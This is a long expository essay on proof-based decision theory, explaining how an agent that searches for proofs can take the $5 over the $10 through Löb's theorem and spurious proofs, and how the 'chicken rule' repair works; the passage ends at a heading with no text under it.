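# The $5/$10 problem and the Troll Bridge problem in proof-based decision theory

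## How an agent can choose by searching for proofs

The $5/$10 problem and the Troll Bridge problem are two examples in decision theory, the study of how to choose well. Both concern an idealised agent, a computer program that can read its own code and the code of its world, and that chooses an action by searching for mathematical proofs of what would follow from each one. In the $5/$10 problem, the agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and more money is better. The agent can end up taking the $5 because it finds a valid proof that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. This proof holds only because the agent does not take the $10. A known repair blocks the proof, but in the Troll Bridge problem the repaired agent uses the theorem of logic behind that proof to prove that a bridge would blow up if the agent crossed it.

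A person could argue themselves into taking the $5 only as a joke. *5-and-10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared, gives the joke: I always go for the most money, so if I choose the $5, then $5 must be more than $10, so I should choose the $5. This reasoning uses a fact about the chooser to decide what the bills are worth. A formal agent can also end up choosing the $5, without a single faulty step. Explaining how requires two programs, a theory of arithmetic and one theorem about that theory.

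### Why anyone wanted such an agent

A decision theory ranks actions by what would happen if the agent took each one. That question looks ill-formed when the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, because the program has to compare all the actions even though its code rules out all but one. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, starts from this puzzle. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley when they wrote it, and researchers there studied the subject as part of a wider interest in agents that reason about themselves.

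The academic standard is causal decision theory (CDT), which rates an action by what it would cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), rates an action by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. EDT has trouble with agents that can predict their own actions. If an agent is certain that it will not take an action, it gives that action probability zero, and the action's expected result is then zero divided by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*.

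CDT avoids the division by treating the decision as if it came from outside the world. In the usual formal version, one draws a graph of causes and effects, finds the node for the agent's action, cuts the links from its causes and sets its value by hand. Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has a general rule for finding that node when the agent is itself a collection of transistors inside the world the graph describes. They also object that CDT does badly against copies. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. CDT holds the twin's move fixed, with some probability p of cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p, and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defection is worth more for every p, so both programs defect and each gets 1. But the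 outcomes CDT compared include ones in which identical programs return different outputs, which cannot happen.

Predictors raise the same difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. CDT takes both boxes, since the choice can no longer affect the contents, and so tends to find the closed one empty. People disagree about whether this counts against CDT. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory, defends taking both boxes in a version where the boxes are transparent, because the agent is then sure to get $1,000 more than by taking one, even if people who choose this way mostly end up poorer. The $5/$10 problem doesn't depend on this dispute, because it involves no copy or predictor and all sides agree that the agent should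 take the $10.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of the cases with copies and predictors. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being an algorithm that has its own source code S and an input X and must choose an output Y. The algorithm evaluates what happens if it returns Y everywhere it runs. In Dai's original version, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) summarises it in *UDT with Known Search Order*, the agent considers each policy it might follow, works out the expected utility of the universe given that "the algorithm always follows this policy", and adopts the best. Against a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent compares a payoff of 2 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, so it cooperates.

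UDT still lacked an account of what would follow if an algorithm returned something other than what it actually returns. One could try a graph again, with a node for each algorithm as well as for each event. But someone would then have to say when two pieces of code, perhaps in different programming languages, count as the same algorithm, and what else changes when its output changes. Soares and Fallenstein regard both questions as open. Proof search was attractive because it seemed to answer them without anyone having to draw the graph.

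### Two programs that contain each other

An early statement of the idea is Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, in which he credits earlier work by Vladimir Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky. Slepnev models the world as a program U() that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. U() calls the agent, a program A() that returns an action. In the case of the two banknotes, U() runs A() and returns 10 if the result is 10 and 5 if the result is 5. Each program has its own source code and the other's. A technique called quining avoids an infinite regress by letting a program hold a template of its own text and rebuild the whole from it.

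A() searches all proofs up to some fixed length and notes each one that ends in a sentence of the form "if A() = a then U() = u". It then returns the a paired with the largest u it found. A() can't simply run U(), because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and the calculation would never end. In Newcomb's problem, there are short proofs that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box. These proofs use only the code of U(), not the code of A(). This is proof-based decision theory in its first form, which later writers also call modal decision theory, or MUDT.

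An agent that searches for proofs can work out where it occurs in its world, so nobody has to specify this beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a main advantage. Readers of the post asked why the agent doesn't instead substitute each possible action for A(), run the result, and pick the action with the highest utility. That works if the agent knows where in U() it occurs. But the world may contain a second program, written differently, that always returns what A() returns. Substituting an action for one call to A() doesn't change what the second program returns, whereas a proof that assumes A() = a can show that the second program also returns a.

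Their own version searches in a different order. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks for each whether PA (the theory of arithmetic described below) proves that some action leads to it, and returns the first action for which there is a proof. Against a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it tries a payoff of 3 first and finds no proof for either move. Then it tries 2, finds the proof that cooperating leads there, and cooperates. To learn that a proof does not exist, the agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. No computer can do this for every sentence. Soares and Fallenstein accept this limitation because they want to define the best action and don't intend to run the definition. Versions of the agent differ in details such as the order of the search and the rule for stopping, and much of what follows depends on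 these details.

### Sentences about programs as sentences of arithmetic

The agent looks for proofs in a theory that concerns only numbers, so a statement about programs, such as "If A() = 5 then U() = 5", has to be translated into a statement about numbers. Kurt Gödel's coding provides the translation. The text of a program is a string of characters, and a completed run is a finite list of machine states, so each can be coded as a single number. "A() = 5" becomes "there is a number that codes a completed run of program number n, ending in the output 5", where n is the number that codes A. Whether a given number codes such a run is a question about addition and multiplication. The conditional joins two sentences of this sort.

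Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, with a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication and a principle of induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check proofs mechanically and search through them in order of length. PA is consistent if no proof in it ends in a contradiction (written ⊥). If one did, PA would prove every sentence, because anything follows from a contradiction. Proofs can be encoded as numbers, so for each sentence X there is a sentence of arithmetic, □X, that expresses "PA proves X". Thus □⊥ expresses that PA is inconsistent, and its negation ¬□⊥ that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. An agent that draws conclusions only from PA therefore cannot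 establish PA's consistency, although mathematicians who trust PA can argue for it from outside the theory.

Since the early 1970s, logicians have studied □ in a field called provability logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* says the field should interest philosophers because provability in a fixed theory has one exact meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge. Three facts about □ are enough for what follows.

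- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- PA proves □X → □□X.

The arrow means "if … then". The first fact holds because checking a given proof is a finite calculation, which PA can reproduce. The second holds because two proofs can be joined end to end. The third is the first fact, proved inside PA.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved the following.

**If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.**

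If PA proves that X is true whenever X is provable in PA, then PA proves X. PA also proves this fact about itself, written □(□X → X) → □X.

The proof is short, and Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem*, a chapter of a free textbook, prepares for it with a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds, and so does its first part, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is what S says, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists. This paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic, because arithmetic can't express "true" for all its own sentences. It can express "provable", and replacing "true" with "provable" makes the argument valid if we add one premise.

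Take any sentence X for which PA proves □X → X. By the fixed-point lemma, the logical counterpart of quining, there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → X. Informally, L means "if I am provable, then X".

1. PA proves L → (□L → X), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By the first two facts about □, PA proves □L → □(□L → X).
3. By the second fact again, PA proves □L → (□□L → □X).
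4. PA proves □L → □□L, which is the third fact, and so with step 3 it proves □L → □X.
5. The premise is □X → X. With step 4 it gives □L → X.
6. But □L → X is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
7. By the first fact PA therefore proves □L, and with step 5 it proves X.

The proof uses the premise only at step 5, but it does not go through without it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □X → X only for those X that it proves anyway, even though everything PA proves is true. For example, if X is ⊥, then □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would also prove ⊥ by Löb's theorem. A consistent PA therefore does not prove ¬□⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA.

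Using Löb's theorem therefore requires establishing the premise for a particular X, by an argument specific to that X. For most sentences, the only way to do this is to prove X itself. A proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, for example, would not cause there to be infinitely many. Sentences about a program that searches for proofs are different, because the program acts on what it finds, and a proof that it will do something may cause it to do it. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem for researchers in this field. His short explanation of why they keep citing it, included in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

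### What "if" means in these proofs

The "if" of PA is material implication, so "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. It is therefore true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. "If" works differently in everyday speech, where few people would accept "if Paris is in Spain, then I am a millionaire" merely because Paris is in France.

Suppose a deterministic agent A() returns 10. Then "A() = 5" is a false sentence of arithmetic, like "7 is even", so every conditional of the form "if A() = 5 then ..." is true. This includes "if A() = 5 then U() = 5", but also "if A() = 5 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 5 then U() = 1,000,000". In a later post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) wrote that, on this reading, choosing differently would have made Santa appear. He called such conditionals "silly", as opposed to "serious" ones, and admitted that nobody could say exactly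 what the difference was. Benson-Tilsen describes the fault more closely, explaining that the truth of such a conditional doesn't come from any relationship between the universe and agents that take the action.

A conditional about an untaken action can thus be true without indicating what the action would bring. A comment under Slepnev's first post shows how badly this can mislead an agent. Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 1000 and any other action yields 5, and the agent has a module that assigns high confidence to two conditionals: if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 1, and if it takes action 2, the utility is 5. The agent compares 1 with 5 and takes action 2. Both conditionals are then true, the second because action 2 does yield 5 and the first because the agent did not take action 1, so checking the module's record for accuracy would reveal no error.

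Proof-based decision theory uses provable conditionals in the hope that they work better than true ones. They do to some extent, because PA does not prove everything that is true. But once PA proves that A() does not return a, it also proves every conditional that begins "if A() = a". Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the searching program evaluates the choices of another program. That program can return High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its only line of code returns Low. PA easily proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore that if it returns Med the outcome is 3. A search that happens to try Med before High then reports Med as the best choice. Slepnev had warned from the start that his method makes sense of "could" only when an agent reasons about itself, and that it fails for other agents.

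### Why the search can succeed at all

An agent that examines its own code seems to be in the same position. If A() halts, PA can prove what it returns by writing out the run step by step, and all the silly conditionals follow. That proof doesn't harm the agent, because the run includes the whole search, so a record of it is longer than any proof the search covers. Shorter proofs could harm it, and Slepnev gives an argument against them that he advises readers to go through more than once.

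Suppose the search found two different utilities for some action a that the agent does not take. Since U() has only one value, the two conditionals together prove that A() does not return a. A few more lines then prove that a leads to any utility at all, including one larger than everything else on the list. The agent returns the action with the largest utility on its list, so it would return a, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA proves only truths, and the length limit leaves room for the extra lines, the search finds at most one utility for each untaken action. If the serious proof is short enough to be on the list, as in Newcomb's problem, that utility is the one from the serious proof.

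The agent cannot go through this argument itself, because it would have to prove that there are no theorems beyond the two it found. That follows only if PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem PA does not prove that it is. One commenter tried to let the agent draw this conclusion, deduce which action it is about to return, and so prove that it will not return the other one. The silly conditionals would then become provable, so the agent chooses well in these cases partly because it cannot prove what it will choose.

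The argument for this protection holds only if the agent collects every proof within the limit before choosing the action with the largest proven utility, and only if the serious proofs fall within the limit. Slepnev was soon dissatisfied with the limit, an arbitrary constant that nothing in the world program determines. But without a limit, the agent must stop at some proof, and the first one it finds may be silly. The agent then rejects the action that the proof marks as bad, which makes the "if" part of the conditional false and the conditional true.

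## The $5/$10 problem: how the agent comes to take the smaller bill

The $5/$10 problem is a small, complete example of a silly conditional that an agent makes true by acting on it. Two informal versions of the story each show part of what goes wrong, but the formal agent reasons differently from both.

### Two informal versions

One version is the joke about a person who reasons that, since they always go for the most money, the $5 must be worth more if they choose it. This person imagines a choice that conflicts with their belief about themselves, and revises the value of the bills instead of the belief. A commenter under the forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* answers that "I am a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, and that anyone who takes the $5 has shown it to be false. Another post, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, objects that we can't learn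 how good an option is from the fact that we chose it in an imagined situation.

In the other version, which LessWrong's entry also calls the heavy ghost problem, an agent looks at every sentence of the form "if I do X, the utility is y" and does the X with the highest y. The agent prefers $10 to $5, so it concludes that it will never choose the $5. "I choose the $5" is then false, and a false sentence implies anything, including that the utility is a million. The agent therefore chooses the $5.

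The joke depends on a belief about the chooser's character, not on material implication, so someone who reads "if" in the everyday way could still fall for it. In the heavy ghost version, the agent uses its preferences only to predict what it will do, and the rest of the argument follows by material implication. But this agent also refutes its own premise by choosing the $5 after concluding that it never will. If the premise were a theorem of PA, PA would have proved a falsehood. An agent that reasons in a sound theory, one that proves only truths, can't go wrong in quite this way.

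In both versions the agent overrates the $5, so it takes the bill and then finds out what it is worth. The formal agent instead underrates the $10, so it never takes that bill and never discovers its mistake. According to the LessWrong entry, whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it can deduce about itself. The argument therefore needs a definite algorithm.

### The algorithm and the proof

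Demski and Garrabrant supply one. In slightly different notation, their two programs are:

```
A():  search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
          "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
          where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
      if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

U():  if A() returns 5, the utility is 5
      if A() returns 10, the utility is 10
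```

The agent takes the $10 by default and switches to the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 is better. U() returns 10 if the agent takes the $10, so one would expect its search to find no such proof.

Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)", which has x = 5 and y = 0. Suppose for now that the search is long enough to find a proof of P if one exists.

1. Suppose □P, that is, suppose PA proves P.
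2. Then the search finds a proof with x > y, so A() returns 5. This follows from the code of A().
3. By the code of U(), if A() = 5 then U() = 5. This is the first half of P.
4. Since A() returns 5, the sentence "A() = 10" is false. The conditional "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is therefore true, and this is the second half of P.
5. So P is true. Steps 1 to 4 are ordinary reasoning about two programs, which PA can carry out, so PA proves □P → P.
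6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The search therefore finds a proof of P, and A() returns 5.

Step 4 uses material implication, step 6 uses Löb's theorem, and the other steps only require reading the code. Every step is valid, and P is true because the agent takes the $5, the utility is 5, and the conditional about the $10 has a false first part. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad outcome, where the conclusion is true only because the agent does not take that action. They use "spurious counterfactual" for the same fault in agents that don't rely on proofs.

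In step 5, PA proves that if P is provable, then P is true. It can prove this because A() is a program that responds to proofs of P. In the discussion of *pitfalls with proofs*, an introduction to the subject, one reader objected that any system able to prove "if this is provable, it is true" must be inconsistent. The objection is correct for a system that proves this for every sentence, but here PA proves it for the single sentence P.

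A reader of another retelling, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, suspected that the agent was missing information. The reader pointed out that anyone offered $5 and told nothing about a $10 bill would take the $5, and that this would not be a paradox. But the agent has the code of U(), and "A() = 10 → U() = 10" is an easy theorem. PA proves both this conditional and the spurious one, and together they correctly imply that A() does not return 10. The agent never compares the two, because it acts only on sentences with x > y, and no sentence with y = 10 qualifies. Slepnev's 2010 agent, which compares everything it can prove within its limit, would have taken the $10.

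*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* also observes that the agent's rule amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I take the $5". This follows from the code. The first half of P always holds, and the second half holds exactly when the agent does not return 10, so PA proves that P is equivalent to "A() = 5". The post gives a starker example, in which an agent can drink a cup of coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. Löb's theorem applies directly, without any mention of utilities, and the agent kills itself. The fault is easier to see here, because a proof that one will do something is not a reason to do it. In the $5/$10 problem, the same rule is harder to recognize because it is written as a comparison of x with y, which looks like a sensible test.

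### Why more thinking does not correct the error

If the agent searches only briefly, it finds no proof with x > y and takes the $10. It takes the $5 only if it searches for long enough, so the extra searching causes the error. Searching even longer doesn't undo the error, because P is a theorem and PA, if consistent, doesn't also prove its negation. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent expects $5 from the $5 bill and gets it, and it never sees what the $10 bill would have brought.

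People also make strange predictions about choices they are sure they won't make. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the $10 and is asked what would have happened if they had taken the $5. The answer is easy if they think only of the money, but if they also think about themselves, they may say something like "I'd have to be blind!" A reply under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes the general difficulty as working out what the agent would have to be thinking, in the world where it takes the $5, to end up doing so. The odd answer is harmless for a person because it concerns the smaller bill, which they had good reason to leave anyway. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the larger bill, which keeps it from taking that bill.

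### Whether the default was rigged

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent needs a proof to take the $5 but not to take the $10. If we swap the two bills, the agent takes the $5 unless it can prove that the $10 is better. It can prove this from the conditionals that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. With two bills, the problem therefore arises only when the default is the better action.

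This makes the algorithm look contrived, but *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives a reason to take it seriously. Fallenstein starts with Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's rule that an agent acts only if it has proved that the action achieves some goal. An agent with this rule can't fall into the trap, because it needs a proof only about the action it actually takes. The "if" part of the conditional is then true, and a sound theory guarantees that the goal follows. If the goal is a utility of at least 7, for example, the agent takes the $10. Fallenstein calls such an agent a satisficer, since it looks for a result that is good enough.

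An agent that wants the best result has to compare actions, so it needs conditionals about actions it will not take. The problem can persist even in realistic agents, which, as Fallenstein points out, will rarely find the best action, let alone prove it is best. A natural design for such an agent is to take a fallback action unless it finds, within some time limit, a proof that another action is better. Fallenstein calls this a meliorizer. With the $10 as the fallback and the $5 as the alternative, it has the same weakness as Demski and Garrabrant's agent. A cautious designer would want the fallback to be a good action, but that is when a spurious proof can make the agent switch to a worse one.

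We could also drop the default and let the agent act on the first proof it finds that favours either bill. Step 2 of the derivation then no longer follows. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that even if P is provable, the search may first reach a proof that favours the $10, and the agent would stop there. To establish step 2, the agent would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier. The post offers this as an objection to the original argument. The objection is sound against the modified agent, but I think it fails against the original argument, because every proof that has any effect in Demski and Garrabrant's algorithm leads to the $5.

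Benson-Tilsen derives the $5 choice line by line and stars two steps that hold only if the agent knows the order of its own search. For instance, the agent has to know that if there is a proof that the $10 yields 0, it will find that proof before any proof that the $10 yields something else. If the starred steps were always available, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

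To see how the order decides the outcome, suppose the agent has an oracle for provability in PA. For each bill, the agent goes through the utilities 0, 5 and 10 in a fixed order and writes down the first one that PA proves the bill would yield. It then takes the bill with the higher number, or the $10 if the numbers are equal. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent always writes down either the true utility or the first one in the order. If PA proves both the true utility and a wrong one for a bill, it proves every utility for that bill, as in Slepnev's argument, so the agent writes down that first one.

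Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent writes 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it does not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent does not take the $10, so it takes the $5.

Now suppose the agent tries 0 first for both bills. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $5, the agent writes 0 for the $5. Whatever it writes for the $10 is at least 0, and ties go to the $10, so it does not take the $5. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take the $5. The agent therefore writes a spurious 0 for the $5, writes 10 for the $10, and correctly takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that, with these two bills, the agent takes the $5 exactly when it tries 0 first for the $10 but not for the $5. Nothing about the bills makes one order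 more natural than another.

### An agent with a supplier of proofs

In the examples so far, the bias was in the agent's rule or in the order of its search. Slepnev's 2012 post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* separates the agent from the search. The agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid and shows that some action is best. The agent favours no action and never accepts a faulty proof.

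The actions are numbered, and action 1 pays 5 while any other action pays 10. Slepnev has a third program, Q(), produce the proof of which action is best. If the agent were instead written as A(p), where p is the proof, p would have to contain a statement about A(p) and so would have to be longer than itself. With Q(), the proof can refer to "the output of Q()", which is a short description of a possibly long text.

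```
U():   if A(Q()) = 1, the utility is 5; otherwise it is 10

A(p):  if p is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
           A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u,
           return a
       otherwise, decide in some other way

Q():   go through all proofs until one of them proves X; return that proof
```

X is the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". It means that action 1 gives a utility of 5 and no other action gives more. Quining allows X to mention Q() while Q() searches for X.

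Suppose PA proves X. Then Q() eventually finds a proof and passes it to the agent. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1, and the utility is 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its condition, that the agent does something other than 1, is false. So if X is provable, X is true, and PA can carry out this argument. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X, so Q() finds a proof and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

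Unlike Demski and Garrabrant's agent, the agent needs a proof that no available action would pay more than the recommended one. But a spurious proof also meets this requirement. Slepnev concludes that an agent needs more than a source of mathematical arguments that is always right, since valid arguments can lead it to take arbitrary actions. *pitfalls with proofs* describes this as a back door. Its robot, Rob, obeys any proof that he will take a certain action, so whoever supplies the proofs controls what he does. A consistent PA can't prove both that Rob takes the $5 and that he takes the $10 in the same situation, so the choice of supplier matters.

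### When the honest proof is the longer one

Slepnev built Q() to mislead, and a designer could avoid programs like it. One safeguard is to have the agent look at short proofs first. Demski and Garrabrant note that this works in the simple $5/$10 problem, because the intended conditionals follow directly from the code of U(), while the spurious proof has to go through Löb's theorem.

The safeguard depends on the world being easy to compute. Slepnev asks what happens if U() runs a long, complicated calculation before it returns 10. A genuine proof that another action is better than action 1 must then establish the result of that calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it never uses that part of the code. It only has to show that U() returns 5 for action 1 and that the agent takes action 1. Any statement of the form "if the agent takes another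 action, then U() returns this amount" then follows, because its "if" part is false. If the calculation is long enough, the spurious proof is shorter than the genuine one, and an agent that first considers the actions likely to have short proofs could find it unintentionally.

In another variation, U() returns 0 instead of 10 after the long calculation. Action 1 is now the better choice, but the agent may take it because of the same spurious proof, and an observer who saw only the choice would find nothing wrong.

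Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that we can make the shortest proof spurious by replacing the world program with another that PA proves equivalent but that is harder to predict. The shortest proof will then bypass the complicated part. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* predicts the same for agents in a world as complicated as ours, and says that the honest proof will probably come first only in simple cases.

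Proof length could also serve as a test for conditionals instead of as a search order. In a comment on Slepnev's 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader suggested calling a conditional silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first part or prove its second. The reply was that someone could tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, which could make the test fail in the same way. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the system lists its proofs, and nobody knew how to reason formally about that. The reader also suggested trusting any conditional that can be proved without looking at the agent's code. "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5" and "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10" both pass this test. But the reader doubted that every serious conditional would, and the agent may have to find its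 own copies in the world program before it can prove anything useful.

### What a finite search needs

The derivation assumed that the search finds a proof of P if one exists. A real program stops searching at some point. Let k be the length of the longest proof the agent checks, and write □ₖP for "PA proves P with a proof of length at most k". If □ₖP holds, the agent finds a proof and returns 5, and P is true as before. So PA proves □ₖP → P.

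Löb's theorem requires the stronger premise □P → P. PA can't rule out in advance that P is provable, but only by proofs longer than k. In that case the search would fail, the agent would take the $10, and P would be false. The ordinary theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to an agent with a limit on proof length.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) closes this gap with a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and speed. The theorem is "parametric" because it covers sentences that contain a number such as k, as P does here, since the limit is part of the agent's code. Roughly, if PA can prove □ₖP → P for all large k by one general argument, then it can also prove P for all large k in the same way. Writing a particular limit into the general proof gives the proof for that limit, and adds only about as many symbols as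 k has digits, which is seven for a limit of a million. As k increases, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof, and for all larger k the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The Löbian proof can fit within the limit, unlike a step-by-step record of the agent's run, because it derives the result of the search from the agent's code without going through the search.

The limit needed could still be far beyond the reach of any real computer. The number of texts to check grows exponentially with their length, and *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes an agent that checks the first 10^(10^100) candidates. The bounded theorem shows that the $5 choice doesn't depend on an infinite search or an oracle, but it doesn't imply that a program anyone could run today would make that choice.

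Critch was mainly interested in a case where self-fulfilling proofs are welcome. Two programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. With a large enough limit, both cooperate, for much the same reason that the agent above takes the $5, although one might expect both searches to fail. Earlier work got programs to cooperate by having each check that the other's code was identical to its own. That check fails if the codes differ even trivially, but proof search doesn't need them to match.

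### Who found the problem

The name "5-and-10 problem" seems to be older than the formal version. Fallenstein's note appears to refer, when it introduces the term, to a comment under Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which was published before Slepnev wrote down his proof-searching agent.

Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and a forum user called orthonormal then asked for a formal version of the worry, and Slepnev answered in March 2012 with his construction using Q(). He had already warned, in his December 2011 post, that a decision based on a silly conditional can make the conditional true. The 2012 post described an agent for which one could prove that this happens.

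Fallenstein's note came out of a MIRI workshop in December 2013 and treats Slepnev's construction as the standard example. Fallenstein moved the discussion from proof suppliers to the design of the agent by asking which decision rules need conditionals about untaken actions. In Benson-Tilsen's paper of August 2014, the agent finds its own proofs, so the order of its search, rather than a supplier, determines which proof it gets.

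Demski and Garrabrant's version, with the $10 as the default, is the easiest to follow, and *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* starts from it. It is also the most open to the complaint about rigging, which the 2012 and 2014 constructions largely avoid. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes another form of the problem, which affects agents that estimate probabilities instead of searching for proofs.

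## The repair: an agent that acts against any proof of what it will do

In the $5/$10 problem, the spurious conditional about the $10 and the genuine one together imply that the agent does not take the $10. The known repair uses this implication. Before comparing utilities, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. This is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

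```
A():  for each action a:
          if PA proves "A() ≠ a", return a
      for each action a:
          find a u for which PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
          if there is none, give up
      return the action with the highest u found
```

This is the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and it uses an oracle for provability in PA. In a comment there, Nesov dates the rule to April 2011, when he worded it "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Members of a decision theory mailing list were then looking for conditions under which an agent without an oracle would find the honest conditionals. When Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle some months later, Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result there.

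### Why the spurious proof disappears

Suppose that the repaired agent faces the two bills and that the spurious proof still exists.

1. PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0".
2. From the code of U(), PA also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10".
3. U() has only one value, so PA proves "A() ≠ 10".
4. The agent's first loop finds this, and the agent returns 10.
5. So PA has proved a falsehood.

Step 4 skips the case where PA also proves "A() ≠ 5" and the agent checks that sentence first. The agent would then return 5, making that sentence false. Either way, PA would have proved a falsehood, so if PA proves only truths, there is no spurious proof. The same argument rules out every other wrong utility for either bill, so the agent finds that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10, and it takes the $10.

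The Löbian argument relied on PA proving □P → P, where P is the sentence that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0. Suppose the repaired agent checks the $10 first. If P is provable, then so is "A() ≠ 10", so the agent takes the $10 and gets 10, which makes P false. We can formalize this reasoning in PA, so PA now proves □P → ¬P instead of the □P → P that Löb's theorem requires.

An agent can consistently follow a rule of defying every proof about what it will do, because it never has to act on the rule. The agent would falsify any proof that it won't take the $10, so a sound theory contains no such proof. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares this with the halting problem. A universal predictor would be a program that can tell whether any given program halts. None exists, because one could write a program that runs the predictor on its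 own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Less ambitious predictors do exist, and an agent can defy them in the same way if it can work out what they would conclude. This need not make their predictions wrong, since a predictor that is correct by construction makes no prediction about such an agent.

"A() = 10" is true but not provable in PA, even though the agent is a deterministic program. PA can prove what an ordinary program does if it halts, because the steps of the run can be written out as a proof. But the repaired agent's run includes answers from the oracle of the form "there is no proof of this", and PA cannot prove any of them. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if PA proved that some sentence has no proof, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

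### What the argument assumes

Slepnev first wrote that a proof of "A() ≠ a" would make the formal system inconsistent. He corrected the post after a reader pointed out that it would only make the system unsound. The difference matters because the agent checks its actions in order. If it checks $10 first and PA proves "A() ≠ 10", then PA can also prove "A() = 10" by following the agent's code, so PA is inconsistent. If PA instead proves "A() ≠ 5", the agent returns 5 only if PA does not prove "A() ≠ 10", and PA can't confirm that. PA would then have proved a falsehood without necessarily contradicting itself, so we have to assume that PA is sound to exclude this case.

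Hardly anyone doubts that it is, but the agent can't use the assumption. Another reader asked whether the formal system could itself prove that there are no spurious conditionals, and Slepnev confirmed that it couldn't.

The last line of the program contains a further assumption, that the agent can tell which of two utilities is higher. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* argues that the algorithm works for whole numbers and fractions but not for utilities that are arbitrary real numbers. ("cousin_it" is Slepnev's name on the forum.)

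### The rule without an oracle

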